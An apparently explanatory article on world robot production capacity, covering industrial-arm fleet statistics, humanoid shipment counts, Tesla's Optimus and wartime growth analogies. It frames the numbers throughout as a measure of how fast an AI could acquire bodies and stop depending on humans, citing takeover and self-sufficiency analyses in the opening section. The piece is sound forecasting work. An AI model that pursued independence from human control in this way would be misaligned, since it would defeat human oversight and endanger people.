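# Robot production capacity and how fast an AI could acquire physical bodies at scale

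## How robots are counted and how the growth of a fleet is measured

Robot production capacity is the number of robots that the world's factories can make in a year with the plant, parts and workers they have. It comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence because even a very capable AI is software running on chips that need a lot of physical upkeep. People run the power stations, replace failed parts and make new chips. An AI without bodies of its own needs those people, and how long it would need them depends on how many robots there are, what they can do and how fast industry could make more.

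In a January 2026 essay, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, called an AI population "self-sufficient" if it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. Just to keep running, such a population would need large numbers of robots to maintain its power supply and the buildings that house its chips. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch them into chips and build data centers for them. According to an older post by the research group AI Impacts, the processors that run AI last about five to seven years, and much of the know-how for replacing them is in the minds of engineers around the world. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, an analysis of how AI might accelerate physical production, argues that faster industrial growth could bring an AI takeover sooner, because many routes to takeover depend on controlling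 new physical infrastructure.

### What counts as a robot

The word "robot" covers machines that have little in common. An industrial robot is a reprogrammable arm with several axes of movement, usually fixed in place in a factory, where it welds, paints, assembles or passes parts to another machine. A humanoid is shaped roughly like a person so that it can work in places and use tools designed for people. Quadrupeds walk on four legs and mostly do inspection, security and surveillance. Wheeled robots range from household vacuum cleaners to carriers that move goods around warehouses. Drones fly and carry cameras, parcels or weapons.

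These machines can do some tasks without a human operator much better than others. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a task-by-task review of the evidence for the research group Epoch AI, found that autonomous navigation is already in commercial use, with robots delivering food in several cities, moving goods in warehouses and inspecting remote infrastructure. Handling objects is much less advanced. Warehouse picking works because the task is simple and the owner can design the surroundings to suit the robot. Amazon's Vulcan arm, for instance, picks and stows a huge variety of items at close to human speed, but it works in a zone without people and can hardly move from its spot. Most other handling and assembly was still in the laboratory in February 2026.

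Wheeled robots, quadrupeds and drones mostly travel and inspect things, while robot arms handle objects but stay in one place. An AI that wanted to replace a repair crew would need both abilities in one machine, or several machines that worked well together, which is why humanoids attract so much attention despite their small numbers.

### Five million arms

The standard statistics come from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association that has compiled them for three decades. According to its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), about 5 million industrial robots were in use at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024. China installed 354,000 of those, or 59%. The United States was second with almost 38,500, just ahead of Japan. The federation expects 655,000 installations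 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

The large majority of the five million installed robots follow a script (or a human operator) in surroundings that engineers arranged around them, so the total is not comparable to a workforce of five million people. Rivière and Denain describe an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times, and a robot in a pharmaceutical plant that moves vials between fixed positions.

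The official definition is also more modest than it sounds. In *World Robotics 2025*, the federation's statistical yearbook, Müller (2025) explains that "reprogrammable" means a technician can change the arm's motions without altering the hardware, and "multipurpose" means the arm can take on a different application if it is physically altered. The definition excludes the gripper or welding torch at the end of the arm. Often a specialist company buys the bare arm, fits it out and builds it into a larger system with conveyors and machine tools. If an AI took over the software of all these arms, it would control many welding and loading stations, but each would remain at its place on the production line and couldn't go elsewhere to do other work, such as changing a fuse at a substation.

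The arms would still be useful to an expanding robot industry, because many of them are in industries that a manufacturer of humanoids would draw on. Of the 354,000 that China installed in 2025, 96,400 went to electronics plants, 78,900 to carmakers and 78,700 to the metal and machinery industry, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

The figure of five million robots is an estimate. Japan's robot association reports a figure for Japan. For every other country, the federation adds up the last 12 years of installations, assuming that each robot leaves service at the end of its twelfth year. Müller acknowledges that this assumption is weak. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that the average life might be closer to 15 years, which would make the true fleet larger. But many of the cheap robots of recent years probably last less than five years, which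 would make it smaller.

The federation's count of industrial robots also excludes mobile robots, which it classes as service robots, and equipment built for a single purpose, such as automated storage systems and the machines that load machine tools. Most of the more than one million robots in Amazon's warehouses are therefore presumably missing from the five million. When someone mounts an arm on a wheeled base, the federation counts the arm as an industrial robot and the base as a service robot. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a reprint of the federation's release, reports 2025 sales of almost 250,000 professional service robots, including 117,500 for transport and logistics, and about 34.2 million consumer robots. Those totals cover a sample of 238 suppliers, and the federation does not scale them up to the whole industry, so the real numbers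 are probably higher.

### Fleet and output

The fleet is the number of robots at work at a given moment, and output is the number factories make in a year. News reports often confuse the two, though fleet and output can change quite differently.

Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, 2% below the 2022 peak, according to the trade publication All About Industries. The fleet still grew over those two years because factories added more than half a million robots each year and retired far fewer. In 2025 the fleet grew 9% to 5 million, a net gain of roughly 410,000. Just over 600,000 new robots were installed that year, so about 190,000 old ones must have dropped out of the count. Under the 12-year rule, these were mainly robots installed in 2013.

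If output holds steady for long enough, the fleet settles at annual output multiplied by service life in years. At 600,000 robots a year, a life of 12 years gives a fleet of 7.2 million, while a life of five years gives 3 million. In a debate with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gave the extreme example of a humanoid that runs for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out. If nobody could repair such robots, factories making a million a year would keep only about 19,000 at work at any one time.

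A country's robot installations also differ from its production, because production includes robots built for export and installations include imported ones. In 2025, China's output of industrial robots rose 28%, according to national statistics bureau figures reported by Global Times, while installations in China rose 20%.

### Doubling times

Growth rates are easier to compare as doubling times. Something that starts at N₀ and grows at a constant rate *r* reaches N₀e^(*rt*) after *t* years. It has doubled when e^(*rt*) equals 2, and solving for *t* gives

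doubling time = ln 2 / growth rate ≈ 0.693 / growth rate.

By this formula, a fleet that grows 9% a year doubles in 0.693 / 0.09, or 7.7 years. This is slightly too low because the formula assumes continuous growth, while 9% is the rise from one year to the next. The exact figure is ln 2 / ln 1.09, or 8.0 years. The federation reports that the fleet has more than doubled in seven years, so growth averaged a little over 10% a year and was somewhat slower than usual in 2025. It forecasts even slower growth in installations, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. That is about 7% a year, which would double output in roughly ten years.

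The humanoid industry made about 10,000 robots in 2025, and the most aggressive forecasts reach 1 billion a year. Getting there would require output to grow 100,000-fold, which takes about 17 doublings (17 doublings multiply a quantity by 131,072). If output doubles every year, that takes about 17 years. If it doubles every six months, it takes a little over eight. At the recent growth rate of industrial arms, it would take well over a century.

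*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates the 2025 output of five kinds of robot and the doubling time of that output from 2022 to 2025. The right-hand column below converts the doubling times into yearly growth.

| Kind of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time of output | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months | 300% |
| Quadrupeds | about 81,000 | 10 months | 130% |
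| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months | 9% |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 42 months | 22% |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months | 29% |

The wheeled robots are mostly vacuum cleaners, and the total is close to the federation's count of consumer robots. The estimate for arms dates from April 2026, before the federation published its figure of more than 600,000.

Over a long enough period, the growth rate matters far more than the starting number. Robot arms start 36 times ahead of humanoids, a lead of about five doublings. If both trends continued, humanoids would reach a billion a year in eight years and arms in 88.

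Trends do not always continue, and even for slow, steady ones the estimated doubling time depends heavily on the years chosen. The estimate for arms was 98 months, but the federation's installation figures give different results. From the 2022 peak to 2025, output grew less than 3% a year, which implies a doubling time of about 25 years. The 11% rise in 2025 alone implies under seven years.

### Fast doubling from a tiny base

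The six-month doubling time for humanoids deserves the least weight of any number in the table, and Denain and Rivière think so too. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand takes some extra floor space and a few more orders to suppliers, but going from 500,000 to a million takes as much new capacity as the industry would already have, including factories nobody has built and parts, such as precision gears, that suppliers do not yet make in that quantity.

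Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies that use them to generate training data for AI (*Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, 2026). Laboratories need a limited number of robots, so a market built on that demand can double several times and then stall unless the robots start to do work worth what they cost.

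The sources also disagree on how many humanoids there were. The federation's figure of 7,000 covers full-size machines (taller than 140 cm) for industrial and professional use, with or without legs, and excludes consumer and military models. China Daily's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026) puts worldwide shipments at about 13,000, and Epoch AI estimates 16,000. Companies' own milestones are just as hard to interpret. When the Shanghai firm AgiBot announced its 15,000th robot, The Robot Report noted that it was a humanoid torso on wheels. The highest of the three figures is more than double the lowest, a difference equal to over half a year of growth at the claimed pace.

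Small errors in the growth rate change the projection much more. Extending the humanoid trend to 2031 gives about 75 million robots a year, a projection that Denain and Rivière label as much more speculative than the others. If the doubling time is nine months instead of six, the same starting point yields only about 4 million. Three years of data from such a new industry are not enough to distinguish between these two cases.

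The trend still has some value. Humanoid output has grown faster than that of many products at a similar stage, and manufacturers have barely begun to automate their production lines, so the pace could last. In Cotra and Lee's debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate, as people do for solar panels and batteries, if everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and output was doubling every year. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs fall predictably once a product takes off, but doubted that durability and ease of repair would improve as predictably. It seems right to extrapolate costs but not durability or ease of repair. The trend for quadrupeds is slower than for humanoids but more trustworthy, since customers already buy quadrupeds to do a job.

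Forecasts built on these numbers fall into four groups. In the slow forecasts, useful humanoids stay scarce for decades. In the mobilization forecasts, a breakthrough in robot capabilities leads to something like a wartime production drive, and output reaches millions a year within about three years. In the self-reproduction forecasts, robots build the factories that build robots, and the whole industrial base doubles about once a year. The fastest forecasts reach a billion robots a year soon after superhuman AI arrives, or doubling times of only weeks.

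## The slow view: humanoids are being built, but few yet do useful work

The slow forecast holds that weak demand will limit production. Laboratories and theme parks will buy a limited number of humanoids, but nobody will buy millions until the machines can earn back their cost by doing ordinary paid work. Until then, nobody will build factories to make them in the millions, and parts suppliers won't expand to serve those factories. People who hold this view expect general-purpose robots to stay scarce well into the 2030s. If they are right, an AI that needed bodies would have to wait at least that long, however well it could reason.

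Payback time, the time a machine takes to produce value equal to its cost, shows how good a robot has to be. Suppose a humanoid costs $100,000 and does the work of someone who costs an employer $25 an hour, but at half the speed. Over 2,000 hours a year it saves $25,000, so it pays for itself in four years, ignoring electricity, repairs and technician visits when it gets stuck. At $35,000, it would pay for itself in 17 months. If the $100,000 robot's hands wear out after one year, it may never pay for itself.

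### Why hands lag behind reasoning

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play checkers or do intelligence tests as well as an adult, but very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec attributed it to evolution, which has been refining sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People underestimate the older skills because they use them without thinking.

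The AI models of 2026 still show this pattern. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese report from October 2026, describes a test in which four general-purpose models controlled simulated robots. They easily beat specialist robot-control software at following instructions and spatial understanding, but all four lost to a specialist model at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. In one episode, the controlling model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the testers added a hint to hold the pot by its handles, the robot lifted it cleanly with both hands.

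Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that this gap will last. Brooks co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and began building humanoids in 1992. A humanoid needs near-human dexterity to take over a person's job without changes to the workplace. After more than 60 years of research, the usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for real industrial work.

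Companies such as Figure and Tesla hope to solve the problem by training neural networks on large amounts of video of people using their hands. Brooks thinks the videos leave out touch, the most important information. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long, although she can see as well as before.

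Brooks argues that machine learning mastered speech, images and text, which once looked just as hard, because engineers had already found ways to capture each signal and keep what mattered in it. Telephone engineers, for example, had spent decades working out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. This estimate is the weakest part of the essay, because it comes from Brooks's own rule of thumb about how slowly robot technologies mature after they first work in a laboratory, not from anything specific to hands. The argument about data is stronger, but it applies mainly to learning from ordinary video. When a reader suggested other kinds of sensor, Brooks replied that the essay was not arguing against those.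 Much of the criticism therefore doesn't apply to a company that puts good touch sensors in its robots' fingers, although the company has to collect the data from scratch.

The success of language models also counts against Brooks's view. Most researchers, including Brooks, had thought that a machine would need some experience of the world to use language well, and they were surprised when models trained on text alone succeeded. Brooks has a commercial interest too, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors.

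Brooks predicts that in fifteen years there will be plenty of machines called "humanoids", but with wheels for feet, one to three arms and, in many cases, simple two-fingered grippers. Different models would do different jobs. An AI could use such a fleet, but it would need a suitable machine for every task that people now do with the same pair of hands.

### Four conditions for large-scale use

*Humanoid robots*, by the consultancy McKinsey, lists four things that makers must achieve before humanoids can spread beyond pilot projects: safe operation around people without fences, enough running time to cover a shift, better dexterity and mobility, and a far lower price.

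Safety is hard because a walking robot can fall on someone. Powerful motors keep it balanced, and if they fail to correct a stumble, its metal legs can swing with great force. Larger humanoids are more dangerous because a robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much, and Brooks estimates that its motors must put in at least eight times the energy. He advises people to stay at least three meters away from a full-size robot while it walks. At Amazon, the humanoid Digit carries bins in areas partly closed off from workers. A safety standard for humanoids, ISO 25785-1, was still in development when McKinsey wrote.

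McKinsey reports that most humanoids work for two to four hours on a charge, while shifts last eight to twelve. Swappable batteries are a plausible fix, but dexterity is much further from being solved. A human hand has 20 to 27 degrees of freedom, or separate ways it can move, and most robot hands have far fewer that a controller can use independently. McKinsey puts the price of a typical prototype at $150,000 to $500,000 and thinks it must fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 for humanoids to compete with human labor in most industries.

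Unlike Brooks, McKinsey treats safety and running time as the most urgent of these problems, because a robot that carries bins along a mapped route doesn't need dexterous hands. On that view, humanoids could find a market well before they have such hands. But the market would be limited, since the pilots McKinsey describes mostly involve moving parts and bins or inspecting hazardous sites, and wheeled machines already do some of that work.

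Makers have advanced fastest on price. Bank of America estimates that the parts for a Chinese humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and will cost less than $17,000 by 2030 (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060*). Western pilot models still cost $90,000 to $100,000 each to make. The Chinese company Unitree sells its G1 for $13,500, well below McKinsey's target. But McKinsey says Unitree's cheapest humanoids have limited safety features and can carry almost nothing, so they suit research and demonstrations better than industrial work. Their low prices are therefore little evidence of when a useful humanoid will be affordable.

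For an AI trying to do without people, fences and safety certificates would matter less because its factories would have nobody in them, and one robot could change another's battery. Dexterity would matter more, because an employer can give robots the easy tasks and leave awkward repairs to staff, but an AI without human helpers would need robots that could do both.

### What factories shipped in 2026

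Makers shipped far more humanoids in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but the published counts differ by more than a factor of two.

| Source of the count | Robots covered | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | worldwide | about 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | worldwide | more than 22,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Chinese makers only | more than 30,000 |
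| China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | Chinese makers only | more than 40,000 |

ChinaTechNews (2026) listed the three lower counts together. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reported the highest count, which the committee released at a robot trade conference in Beijing.

Estimates of global shipments differ partly because they count different numbers of robots from AgiBot, the largest maker. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), which reports the 19,100 total, gives AgiBot about 8,400 robots and Unitree about 5,900. AgiBot, citing Counterpoint, says it shipped 9,700 and had 43.1% of the world market, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That share implies a world total of about 22,500. AgiBot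 therefore accounts for 1,300 of the 3,400-robot difference between the two research firms' totals. A likely reason is that the firms define "humanoid" differently, as some analysts might leave out AgiBot's wheeled models.

AgiBot and Unitree can't explain the gap between 22,500 and 40,000, because they account for about three-quarters of the market in the lower counts. If the committee is right, smaller companies shipped more than 20,000 robots between them, but Smart Analytics Global found fewer than 5,000. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, and a research firm could easily miss some. The committee may also include small educational and entertainment robots, or count orders and finished robots as shipments. The range from 19,000 to 23,000 is more credible, because the two highest figures come from bodies that exist to promote the industry.

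Shipments grew fast by any of these counts. Smart Analytics Global counted about 5,100 in the first half of 2025, so shipments nearly quadrupled in a year. That is a doubling time of a little over six months, almost the same as Denain and Rivière's estimate for 2022 to 2025. Any prediction that the trend would break as soon as laboratories had enough robots has been wrong so far.

It is less clear what the robots do once they arrive. According to TechNode, industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier. That suggests a move out of the laboratory, though "commercial" is a broad category. A Chinese researcher quoted in Global Times lists industry, cultural tourism, research and education as the growing markets, and the article shows an AgiBot robot performing a tea ceremony at a theme park. In a more practical use, a humanoid called Tien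 Kung 3.0 checked high-voltage cabinets for faults at the Beijing conference, and its maker told Tao and Zhang that such robots were already at work in several provinces. This work is directly relevant to an AI that has to keep its own power on, though finding a fault takes much less dexterity than repairing it.

The makers' accounts give some idea of how much customers will pay. AgiBot's revenue for the first half of 2026 was close to 2 billion yuan, or about $300 million, nearly double its revenue for all of 2025. Spread over 9,700 robots, that is at most $31,000 each. Unitree made a profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months, so a company that sells humanoids can make money. But its revenue, which also includes robot dogs, grew 56%, a rate at which it would double in about 19 months, while worldwide humanoid shipments roughly quadrupled. If many of the new robots are cheap, the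 industry is growing more slowly in value than in units.

### Tesla's Optimus

Tesla has the largest plans of any humanoid maker and a poor record of meeting them. In June 2024 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders that more than a thousand of its Optimus humanoids, perhaps a few thousand, would be working at Tesla in 2025. In March 2025 Musk told staff that the company hoped to build about 5,000 that year, or nearly 100 a week. Tesla was still making only a few dozen a week in the second quarter of 2026.

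Production then rose quickly. In early May 2026, Tesla stopped making its Model S and Model X cars at Fremont, California, converted their assembly line to Optimus and reassigned their workers and engineers to the robot. Output reached several hundred a week in August, about ten times the second-quarter rate, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Information. Managers were aiming for more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year and eventually about 20,000 a week, or roughly a million a year.

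Tesla kept most of these robots for testing, training and collecting data rather than productive work. The few in its factories worked under supervision in tightly controlled areas, on tasks that engineers had programmed in advance. Tesla intends to sell a different version, which must first pass stricter durability tests.

The hands have been the hardest part to build. Lambert describes hands that break, parts that arrive on the assembly line misaligned, and suppliers that can't maintain quality as volumes rise. This fits Brooks's point that jointed fingers don't last long. Better AI would not fix the problem directly, and might make it more urgent, because a robot that can do more tasks will use its hands more.

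Musk's latest targets are still very large. On an earnings call in October 2026, he said that Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of a line at Fremont able to make a million robots a year (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). He said reaching that rate would probably take "a year, maybe longer", with the first shipments to customers in 2027. In December, he gave the fourth quarter of 2027 as the likely date for large-scale production (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*). He has also promised a line in Texas for 10 million a year, about 17 times the number of industrial robots installed worldwide in 2025.

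If large-scale production means the full 20,000 a week, Tesla would have to double its output about every three months from August 2026 until the end of 2027. Output grew much faster than that between spring and August, but from only a few dozen robots a week. The Fremont conversion shows that a car company can free up a large building and a trained workforce within months, but not that suppliers can deliver a million sets of hands or that anyone will want the robots.

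### Announced capacity at other makers

Other companies have made similar announcements on a smaller scale. Agility Robotics, which makes Digit, announced a factory in Oregon in 2023 with an eventual capacity of 10,000 robots a year. Figure announced one in California in 2025 with an initial capacity of 12,000. UBTech, a Chinese maker of factory humanoids, has said it would be able to build 5,000 a year in 2026 and 10,000 in 2027.

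At full capacity, Agility and Figure would together make 11,000 robots in six months. But Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026, and Chinese makers had more than 97% of them, so all other companies together shipped fewer than 600. Some of those companies, like Tesla, may have kept robots for their own use, but probably not ten thousand. UBTech's claim is more believable, because Chinese makers other than AgiBot and Unitree shipped about 4,500 robots in the same count, and UBTech could have made a good part of those.

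AgiBot is the clearest example of a company that has moved from plans to volume production, with 20,000 robots built in total by September 2026. For the other companies, announced capacity is the number of robots a factory could build if it had the parts and customers. At the American factories, it has predicted deliveries poorly.

### How fast the robots' skills are improving

The best reply to the slow view is that robots' skills are improving much faster than its supporters expected. For example, in July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a family of models that control a humanoid's whole body. According to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a humanoid called Apollo succeeded 76.3% of the time at picking things up from a shelf, but only 45.7% of the time from the floor. With a many-fingered hand, it succeeded 92% of the time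 at unscrewing a light bulb and 36% at screwing one in, presumably because the thread has to line up, which a person does largely by feel. It tied a trash bag in 44% of attempts.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a successor less than four months later. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a newer Apollo picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them, with 96% success. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the new model doubled the success rate on some tasks and worked up to 30% faster. Apollo's maker, Apptronik, said that a few weeks of extra training had considerably improved performance, and that little of the gain was lost when the robot moved to the real production line.

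This is real factory work, and in September 2025 it would have looked like a good answer to Brooks. But it is a proof of concept, and the companies have not disclosed how many attempts the robot made or whether it kept up with the line. Even a 96% success rate is low for a factory. If the figure refers to single brackets and the robot picks two a minute, it makes about five mistakes an hour. A job with 20 steps, each with a 96% chance of success, finishes without an error only 44% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 98%. Robots can often notice a mistake and try again, but the lost time costs money.

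General-purpose language models can now control humanoids too, although they were not designed mainly for that. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several of them on ten household and industrial tasks, using a simulated Unitree G1. Each model had five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Earlier robots were expensive to retrain because they needed hundreds of demonstrations, so a robot that learns a job from five attempts would be far more useful. But a simulated robot's fingers don't wear out as real ones do, and simulators model contact between soft or slippery objects badly.

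Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the same progress across many tests. Playground, a company that evaluates robot-control systems, compares them by the odds that one beats another. The best system's odds improved more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, after improving 2.4-fold in the year before. A ninefold gain turns an even contest into nine wins out of ten. On five benchmarks Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in those three months. On tasks that need precision, the leader's odds rose 21-fold after a year of no measurable progress.

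Playground projects that if this pace holds, the top system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, in minutes and for about $12 each. Three months is a short basis for a one-year projection, and most of the jump came from two new language models. Playground also says that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, that the most capable systems cost the most to run and that robots are still slow. In the October test that 新智元 described, one system took an average of 32.5 minutes on the instruction-following tasks, even with its full set of sensors and feedback.

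Moravec's paradox is therefore a weaker argument for decades of scarcity than it was in 2025. Robot control software is improving at roughly the pace of other AI software, so a forecast that depends on it staying poor until the late 2030s looks hard to defend. Hands are a different problem, because better control can make up for some of their weaknesses but cannot add missing sensors or make a worn tendon last longer. Engineers have to design, test and manufacture better hands, and testing whether a hand lasts three years in normal use may take much of that time.

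Bank of America's analysts argue that aging workforces, labor shortages and high staff turnover make humanoids attractive even before they fully match people. An employer who can't fill a night shift, for example, will accept a robot that is slower than a person and perhaps fairly clumsy.

### What the bank forecasts imply

Bank of America's forecast is often the one that cautious people cite, because it has the humanoid market growing over decades and puts most household robots in the 2040s. Its figures for the next few years still imply fast growth. As Lichtenberg reports, the bank expects shipments to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. That is a 13.3-fold increase in four years, so

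doubling time = 4 × ln 2 / ln 13.3 ≈ 1.07 years,

or about 13 months. It works out at 91% a year, slightly above the 86% that the article gives.

The starting point of 90,000 robots in 2026 may be too high. Makers shipped 19,100 to 22,500 in the first half of the year, so they would have to ship about 70,000 in the second half to reach it. The forecast in TechNode is lower, at 60,000 for 2026 and 500,000 by 2030, a doubling about every 16 months. But forecasts have also been too low. Liao (2026), in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, reports that Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 estimate for China from 28,000 to 50,000 partway through the year.

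All of these forecasts assume that growth will slow sharply. If output kept doubling every six months, it would exceed 16 million a year by 2030, more than ten times Bank of America's figure. The bank also gives little weight to Musk's plans, since at full speed the Fremont line alone would make nearly as many robots as the bank expects worldwide in 2030.

Even so, humanoids would be rare in 2030. If shipments grow steadily from 90,000 to 1.2 million and no robot breaks down, the fleet at the end of that year will be about 2.4 million, or one for every 1,500 people in the world's workforce. The bank expects 3 billion by 2060, which would require the fleet to double about every three years after 2030. Such smooth growth would make sense if robots become a little cheaper and more capable each year. A sudden jump in what they can do would give manufacturers a reason to expand much faster.

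## The mobilization view: millions of robots a year within three years of a breakthrough

The mobilization forecast assumes such a jump. The main estimate comes from an April 2026 Epoch AI study by Denain and Rivière. They suppose that within a few years humanoids, or arms on mobile bases, become able to do most manual work that people do. Billions of people do physical work, so a robot that could replace a worker at a fraction of the cost would face almost unlimited demand. Manufacturers could then raise as much money as they wanted, and only the time it takes to build factories and make parts would limit production.

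The estimate also assumes that human engineers, managers and workers run everything without help from superhuman AI, and that robots don't yet help much to build other robots. Both assumptions keep it low. Denain and Rivière expect robot labor to matter a great deal eventually, but only after the first few waves of production have put many capable robots to work. Their estimate therefore covers roughly the first three years of a robot boom, when an AI would still depend on people for nearly all physical work.

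### Growth after past demand shocks

Denain and Rivière collected past cases in which a demand shock (a sudden large rise in what buyers will pay for) forced manufacturers of complex goods to expand quickly. They used these cases as a reference class, assuming that robot makers would respond in roughly the same way. For each case, they give the factor by which output multiplied each year before and after the shock. The last two columns below are calculated from those factors.

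| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | After ÷ before | Doubling time of output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
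| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock speeds up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. That range leaves out the two extremes, rubber and drones. Dropping them is reasonable for a central estimate, but with only six cases it makes the evidence look more consistent than it is.

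The drone case is also puzzling because a multiplier of 1.32 seems far too low for first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video. Their makers went from artisan workshops to producing more than 2 million a year, with hardly any purpose-built factories at first. Perhaps the multiplier describes a broader category of drone.

Denain and Rivière apply the range to robots by multiplying it by current growth. Quadruped output doubles every 10 months, or grows 2.3-fold a year. A shock would raise annual growth to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold, for a doubling time of five to seven months (they give five to eight). They expect doubling times of 10 to 16 months for arms, wheeled robots and drones, although the same calculation for arms alone gives 10 to 20 months.

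For humanoids they imagine a shock at the end of 2027. They assume that the doubling time will by then have slowed from six months to nine, with output at about 200,000 a year. A nine-month doubling time is a yearly multiplier of 2.52, so after three years output would be between

200,000 × (2.52 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million a year

and

200,000 × (2.52 × 2.2)³ ≈ 34 million a year,

which Denain and Rivière round to 10 to 30 million.

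Much of this comes from the assumed trend, not the shock. Without the shock, three more years of doubling every nine months would raise output to 3.2 million a year. The top of the range would require output to grow 5.5-fold a year for three years, faster than in any of the six cases. It seems safer to assume that humanoid makers would grow about as fast as the wartime industries did. Starting from 200,000 a year, output after three years would be 1.4 million at the growth rate of Soviet tanks, 4.4 million at that of US fighters and 18 million at that of US tanks.

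### Checking the wartime cases

Official records show somewhat slower growth for fighters. According to the Army Air Forces' wartime statistics, *Aircraft and Equipment*, the US government accepted 1,689 fighters from factories in 1940, 4,421 in 1941, 10,780 in 1942, 24,005 in 1943 and 38,895 in 1944. The yearly multipliers are 2.6, 2.4, 2.2 and 1.6, with an average of 2.4 from 1940 to 1943. Denain and Rivière give 2.8, perhaps because they used a different starting year or a different count. With 2.4, the shock accelerated fighter production by a factor of 1.9 instead of 2.2, and the top of the humanoid range falls from 34 million to about 23 million.

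The tank figure matches the production data exactly, but it averages very different years. American factories made 331 tanks and self-propelled guns in 1940, 4,052 in 1941, 24,997 in 1942 and 29,497 in 1943, according to *U.S. arms production*, a compilation of wartime output. Output grew 12-fold in 1941, sixfold in 1942 and by less than a fifth in 1943, then fell to 17,565 in 1944.

A three-year forecast depends only on the average growth rate, regardless of which year had the most growth. But extending that rate into a fourth or fifth year would be a mistake. Denain and Rivière say that producers can sustain accelerated growth for years while demand lasts, which fits fighter production better than tank production.

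Some of the slowdown probably came from falling demand, since an army needs only so many tanks. Buyers of a robot that could do most manual work would take much longer to run out of uses for it. But *Procurement* (Crawford and Cook, 1952), a statistical history of US Army purchasing, says that shortages of workers, materials and factories also slowed the expansion in 1943. The value of everything the War Department bought rose 3.8-fold in 1942, 1.8-fold in 1943 and 1.1-fold in 1944. Robot makers could run into similar shortages before they had met demand.

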